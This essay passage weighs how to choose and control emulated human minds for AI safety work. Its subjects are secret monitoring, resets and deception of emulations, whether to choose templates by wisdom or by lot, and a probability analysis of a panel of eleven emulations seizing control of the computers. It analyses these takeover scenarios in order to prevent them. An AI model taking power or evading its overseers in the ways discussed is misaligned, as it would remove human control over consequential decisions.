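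Most of these methods would be plainly wrong to use on ordinary people. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make the objection through an imaginary emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company locks her in a virtual world, secretly watches her thoughts and tricks her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also finds that she does paperwork best when she thinks she has just come back from a holiday.

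Bradley and Saad list ten possible wrongs in this treatment, including destruction, deception, confinement and denial of the vote. Several would apply to Salamon's repeated tests and Shulman's regular deletions. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might prevent such a system.

One reply is that the company is acting in self-defence, because an untested emulation could cause a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad answer that the company itself created the danger, and that nobody may assassinate innocent scientists just because they could do something terrible. This answer is persuasive against a company that makes emulations for profit, but weaker against a project trying to prevent a worse danger from somebody else's AI. Emma would be just as innocent there, though.

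Another reply is that the person being emulated could consent. Emma is a blend of many people and never agreed to anything, but a single template could accept resets and staged temptations before the scan. Bostrom and Shulman think that digital minds capable of informed consent should not work without it. They warn, however, that consent is not enough when somebody has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant person makes enough copies to form "an enormous exploited underclass". That warning applies to any project that looks for a template who accepts deletion. The template's consent also would not settle the matter if a copy later changed its mind.

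Compensation could meet part of the objection. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early digital minds so that society could compensate them for safety restrictions once better protections existed. A supervisor could apply this to resets by storing each copy's final state instead of deleting it. Storage would be something like a long sleep, and the copy could wake later with its memories intact.

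*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too conservative and too closely modelled on human rights. This seems less of a problem for emulations than for other digital minds, because an emulated person would want many of the same things as the template did. A stored copy would still depend on a promise to run it again. If a project reset 1,000 copies every subjective day at 1,000 times human speed, after one calendar year it would owe a future life to 365 million people, and its successors would have to decide whether to pay for the computers to run them.

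## A chosen few or a panel drawn by lot

If overseers are to think differently from the workers they check, they need different templates, so a careful project would emulate several people. It could choose them for their wisdom, or choose them by lot so that they resembled the public. In September 2025, users of LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, argued over a plan to choose a wise few.

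### Wyeth's first batches

The argument began with *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post by Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo. Wyeth would use recordings of one person's behaviour and brain activity, rather than brain scanners, to train a program to predict what that person will do. At first the program would get current brain data, which would make prediction easy. Trainers would then supply older and older data, so that the program had to learn how the person makes decisions instead of detecting one already made.

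Wyeth hopes that a program trained this way would simulate the person's mind, not just match their behaviour. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that an advanced program trained to imitate humans could cause extinction. Wyeth is more worried, and suspects that very large neural networks would not imitate people safely without further precautions.

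Choosing whom to imitate raises the same problem as choosing whom to scan, except that nobody would have to die, so cautious people might be more willing to volunteer. Wyeth thinks a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. He expects that his own would not scheme against him, and says, half seriously, that he practises for this by not squashing bugs. But if the original is a tyrant, an emulation's loyalty to its original does not help other people. Another forum post, *3. Uploading*, points out that emulations would not automatically share one another's aims, because humans don't.

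One commenter gave Wyeth examples of people he would not want emulated, including a charming chief executive with no apparent concern for others, a manipulative politician, and some of the commenter's own ancestors, who had been free to worship as they chose but left to build communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. The ancestors are the hardest of the three to screen out, because someone who sincerely wants to control how others live could pass every test of honesty.

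Wyeth replied that he would emulate more than ten people once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would have to "band together and enforce norms", as people do now. He would choose the first few batches of people for philosophical competence, to keep a mistaken idea about what is worth wanting from becoming permanent.

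There is a good case for this, because emulations might have to decide what to do with far more resources than any government has had. Someone who can find the flaws in their own values has a chance of correcting them instead of imposing them on everyone. Wyeth also thinks that a mixed group of humans, even with some bad members, would be much less dangerous than the unaligned AI he hopes to prevent.

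### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI risk, worried that emulated people might waste the resources of entire galaxies or do terrible things with them. He accepted that choosing philosophically competent people would ease this worry. But he argued that many people would oppose the plan because the candidates' views would not represent humanity's. For example, philosophical competence tends to go with atheism, so atheists would be heavily overrepresented among the first emulations.

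Dai also asked why the first emulations would bother to emulate everyone else once they had power. He thought power might corrupt them, or that careful reasoning might lead them to selfish values. He preferred to pause AI development for decades while philosophers worked out how to settle such questions. Wyeth would welcome a pause but doubts that governments could maintain a long one, because enforcing it gets harder as computers get cheaper.

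Wyeth said he would not try to rule alone, and would probably put many "rationalists" (as members of the LessWrong community often call themselves) in the second batch. His answer supports Dai's objection. People asked to pick the wisest candidates will tend to pick people who reason as they do and may share their mistakes.

Skill in philosophy may not make people behave better, either. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, found that ethicists behaved no better overall than other professors on matters such as voting, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. These matters involve little power, but in the Swiss experiments on power, even leaders who scored as honest showed no clear resistance to its effects.

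Another commenter feared that people would run private servers full of emulations and abuse them undetected. The commenter argued that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that a democracy is stable partly because its people could overthrow the government. Emulations on a private server could not rise up, so the commenter expected governments to gradually stop defending their rights. Wyeth answered that people would put enormous work into a plan if emulation became practical. He also admitted that humanity's record is poor, since countries with laws against animal cruelty still have factory farms.

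The commenter's argument is a serious problem for Wyeth's plan. Emulations can band together against a bad one only if the bad one cannot switch them off, and that depends on who controls the computers, however wise the emulations are.

### The Irish assembly

Choosing people by lottery, known as sortition, would largely answer Dai's complaint about representation. Ireland has tried it on abortion, one of its most divisive questions. In 2016 its parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 ordinary citizens and a chair appointed by the government. The Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum* explains that the citizens were chosen at random in a way meant to reflect the country's mix of ages, sexes, social classes and regions.

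Their first topic was the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. When the assembly began, a referendum on abortion was "barely imaginable", according to Involve's *The Citizens’ Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum* (2018). Over five weekends, the members heard from 25 experts and reviewed 300 submissions. They then agreed on the wording of the ballots and voted.

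They voted 79 to 12 against keeping the existing wording, according to Business Post's *Huge support for vote on Eighth Amendment*. About two-thirds supported abortion on request, at least in early pregnancy, according to *Overwhelming vote for complete constitutional and legal reform* (2017), a statement by Amnesty International, which had campaigned for change. A parliamentary committee considered the assembly's report and recommended a referendum. On 25 May 2018, voters removed the amendment by 66.4% to 33.6%, according to the Council of Europe.

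87% of the assembly's voting members rejected the wording, compared with about 66% of voters a year later. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a random sample of 91 people would usually be within ten points of the public. But the two questions were different, because members who only wanted to soften the amendment could also vote against keeping it as worded. Five weekends of study may have changed some members' minds, or the people willing to give up five weekends may have been more liberal from the start.

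The Pro Life Campaign called the assembly a "farce" that had abandoned "even the pretence of balance", as Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly report on Eighth Amendment delivered to government* reported. The referendum let everyone who distrusted the assembly vote against its advice, though it could not settle whether the evidence had been balanced. People ruled by a panel of emulations might never get such a vote.

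Ireland's experience is good evidence that people drawn by lot can work through a hard moral question and reach a conclusion that the public accepts. We can't learn much from it about whether such people could be trusted with power, because the Irish members had almost none. Parliament could have ignored them, they gained nothing from voting one way or the other, and they went home afterwards. Like the early Roman dictators, they had a narrow task and no easy way to keep their position.

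More recent assemblies have also mostly given advice. In spring 2025 the European Commission asked about 150 citizens to discuss the European Union's budget. Another of its panels, on democratic resilience, finished in November 2026. AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026) says that around 150 people took part in the panel's final weekend, after three months of discussion. Also in 2026, pilot assemblies in Colchester and Cyprus made 32 recommendations about housing, according to EU-CIEMBLY's *Policy Brief 3*.

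Political scientists disagree about how much such assemblies can achieve. Heimann (2026), in *In Switzerland, the real debate on citizens’ assemblies begins now*, thinks that they are not in crisis and that their most exciting phase is about to start. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, argues that they are not a way to restore trust or stop populism. If Welp is right, people who distrust a scanning project's scientists might not trust its lottery either.

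### How the lottery works

Most people refuse an invitation to join an assembly. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual response rate at 2% to 5%, so 10,000 random invitations would produce 200 to 500 volunteers. Some groups, such as university graduates, accept more often than others. Organisers therefore set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education, then draw a panel that meets all of them.

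Suppose half of a country's adults are graduates, but 300 of the 400 volunteers are. To match the country, a panel of 40 needs 20 graduates and 20 others, so the volunteers must have unequal chances of a seat. Each graduate has a 20 in 300 chance, or about 7%, while each of the others has a 20 in 100 chance, or 20%.

With several quotas, people's chances of selection can become extremely unequal. Climate Assembly UK had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, and quotas for seven characteristics, including views on climate change. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* explains that 88 seats went to people from urban areas because about 80% of the British population is urban. The average volunteer had a 6.4% chance of a seat. The selection method then in wide use picked members one at a time while trying not to break a quota later. It gave some volunteers a chance of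 0.03% or less, typically those with several characteristics that were overrepresented among the volunteers.

Flanigan and colleagues wrote a program called LEXIMIN to make the chances as equal as the quotas allow. It works with whole panels instead of picking one person at a time:

1. Find some panels that meet every quota.
2. Give each panel a probability, choosing the probabilities so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as possible. Then do the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on.
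3. Look for another valid panel that would make the chances fairer. If there is one, add it and repeat the second step.
4. When no further panel would help, draw one panel at random, using the final probabilities.

For the pool of 1,727, this raised the lowest chance of selection from at most 0.03% to 2.6%, and took 67 minutes on an ordinary computer. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits live from lottery machines. Volunteers could check how many panels they were on, and someone on 47 had a 4.7% chance. A scanning project would need a draw at least as open, because whoever could rig it could choose the templates.

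Quotas correct only for characteristics that the organisers measure. A reader of the blog Equality by Lot, commenting on *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), objected that a small group of volunteers does not represent the whole population just because the invitations were random. The objection would be much stronger if accepting meant dying. At the volunteering rates in the earlier example of reckless candidates, a million random invitations would bring in about 100 reckless people and 100 others, the same proportion as when people came forward by themselves. Quotas for age and education would do little to change that proportion.

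A lottery would be more useful against a plot. Suppose a political faction has one trained agent among ten million adults. If the project invites a million of them at random and draws eleven templates from the 200 who accept, the agent has about a one in 180 chance of becoming a template. An agent who could apply directly and impress a selection board might have a much better chance.

### Why anyone should obey them

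Even a project that found the wisest people in the world would have to explain why everyone else should obey them. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some people know better than others what governments should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from knowing better to having that right the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor who knows which operation a patient needs still has no right to perform it without the patient's consent.

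Estlund thinks political power is legitimate only if its justification would be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. No list of the wise would pass, because people could reasonably disagree about who belongs on it. Even if well-educated people generally make better decisions, they may share an unidentified bias that does more harm than their education does good. Dai's example fits this argument, since religious people would have good reason to distrust a test of philosophical competence that mostly atheists passed, even if the test were sound.

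In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan replies that he only needs to show that the incompetent have no right to rule, not that the wise have one. Nobody should have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence, and he thinks the same applies to voters. For a scanning project, this is a better argument for rejecting dangerous or incompetent candidates than for handing power to a few philosophers. Wyeth could also answer Estlund by saying that the first emulations would do research, not govern anyone, but that answer works only as long as they couldn't take over if they changed their minds.

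Estlund's argument does not automatically favour lotteries, because a political system also has to make reasonably good decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a government could settle every dispute by tossing a coin.

In *Against Elections* (2014), Alexander Guerrero argues for choosing legislators by lot because voters know too little to keep watch on their representatives, while wealthy interests know which politicians to fund. He would replace the elected legislature with separate assemblies for subjects such as farming or health. Each would have 300 members serving three-year terms, with a third replaced every year. Nobody could buy the members before the draw, and they would have no election campaigns to pay for.

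Critics object that voters can remove a bad politician but not a bad member of such an assembly. Guerrero can reply that voters seldom notice what their representatives do, and that members of his assembly soon leave anyway. Emulated members would not have to leave. Everyone would know who they were once the draw was over, and a lobbyist or hacker could work on them for as long as the panel lasted. Replacing a third of them every year, as Guerrero suggests, would require new scans, each of which would kill the person scanned unless scanning had become harmless.

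Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that members of an assembly resemble the public when they arrive, but change their minds as they study the evidence, while the rest of the public doesn't. If their decisions are binding, the public has to defer blindly to people who no longer think as it does. The Irish assembly met for only five weekends. Emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would experience 5,000 subjective years in a five-year term, and by the end they might have little in common with the people they were drawn to represent. Ireland let the public decide. A panel of emulations could also leave irreversible decisions to the public, but it would have to pause for months while humans made up their minds.

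### What a panel of eleven can prevent

Wyeth is relying on the good emulations to restrain the bad ones. Suppose a project emulates eleven people, each with a 10% chance of being someone who would seize power, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least *k* of them are bad is

*P*(at least *k*) = the sum, from *j* = *k* to 11, of C(11, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(11 − *j*)

where C(11, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from eleven. The danger depends on how many members would have to cooperate to take control.

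| Members needed to seize control | Chance that the panel has that many bad members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.03% |

Emulating one person would carry a 10% risk of a takeover. Emulating a panel of eleven would make that risk almost seven times as great if any one member could seize the computers. If three members had to act together, the panel would be barely safer than one person, and if a majority had to, it would be more than 300 times safer. Requiring all eleven to agree before anything happened would make a takeover harder still, but it would give any bad member a veto, and there is a 69% chance that the panel would include at least one bad member.

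The table may be too pessimistic in assuming that bad members would work together, since two people who each want to rule might fight. It also assumes that good members would notice a plot and resist it, which may be too optimistic.

Copying could defeat the arrangement unless each member had to share one vote with their copies, like the mayor in the earlier example. The project would also have to prevent any member from controlling the machines that counted the votes.

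The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the same people would usually choose all eleven templates. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the selection goes badly wrong, perhaps because candidates have learned to fake the main test, and that each template then has an 80% chance of being bad. If the selection works, each has a 6.3% chance, so the average is still 10%. The chance that at least one member is bad falls from 69% to 54%, because bad templates now tend to occur together. But the chance of a bad majority rises from 0.03% to about 4.9%, which removes most of the benefit of requiring a majority.

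If separate boards chose different members, the same mistake would be less likely to affect every choice. Drawing lots would avoid the selectors' prejudices, but every member would still come from the few people who accepted the invitation.

Power could also make all the members worse. If holding office raised each member's chance of being bad from 10% to 40%, still independently, the chance of a bad majority would be about 25%. If each member's chance rose above 50%, the panel would be more likely to have a bad majority than any one member would be to be bad. Sharing power among eleven people might corrupt each of them less than giving it all to one, but the Swiss experiments don't show how much less, because they gave every leader sole control.

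A project could use tests to reject the worst candidates and then draw lots among the rest. This would help against people who can fake a test, because a perfect score would give them no advantage over anyone else who passed. In the earlier example of faking, a third of the candidates with perfect scores would abuse power. If the project used the test only to reject the 50 would-be abusers who can't fake it, and drew from the remaining 9,950 candidates, each template would have about a 0.5% chance of being a would-be abuser. Quotas could then bring the panel closer to the public in age, education and religion. Somebody would still have to decide what counted as failing the test, and if only philosophers or engineers decided, Dai's objection would apply to them too.
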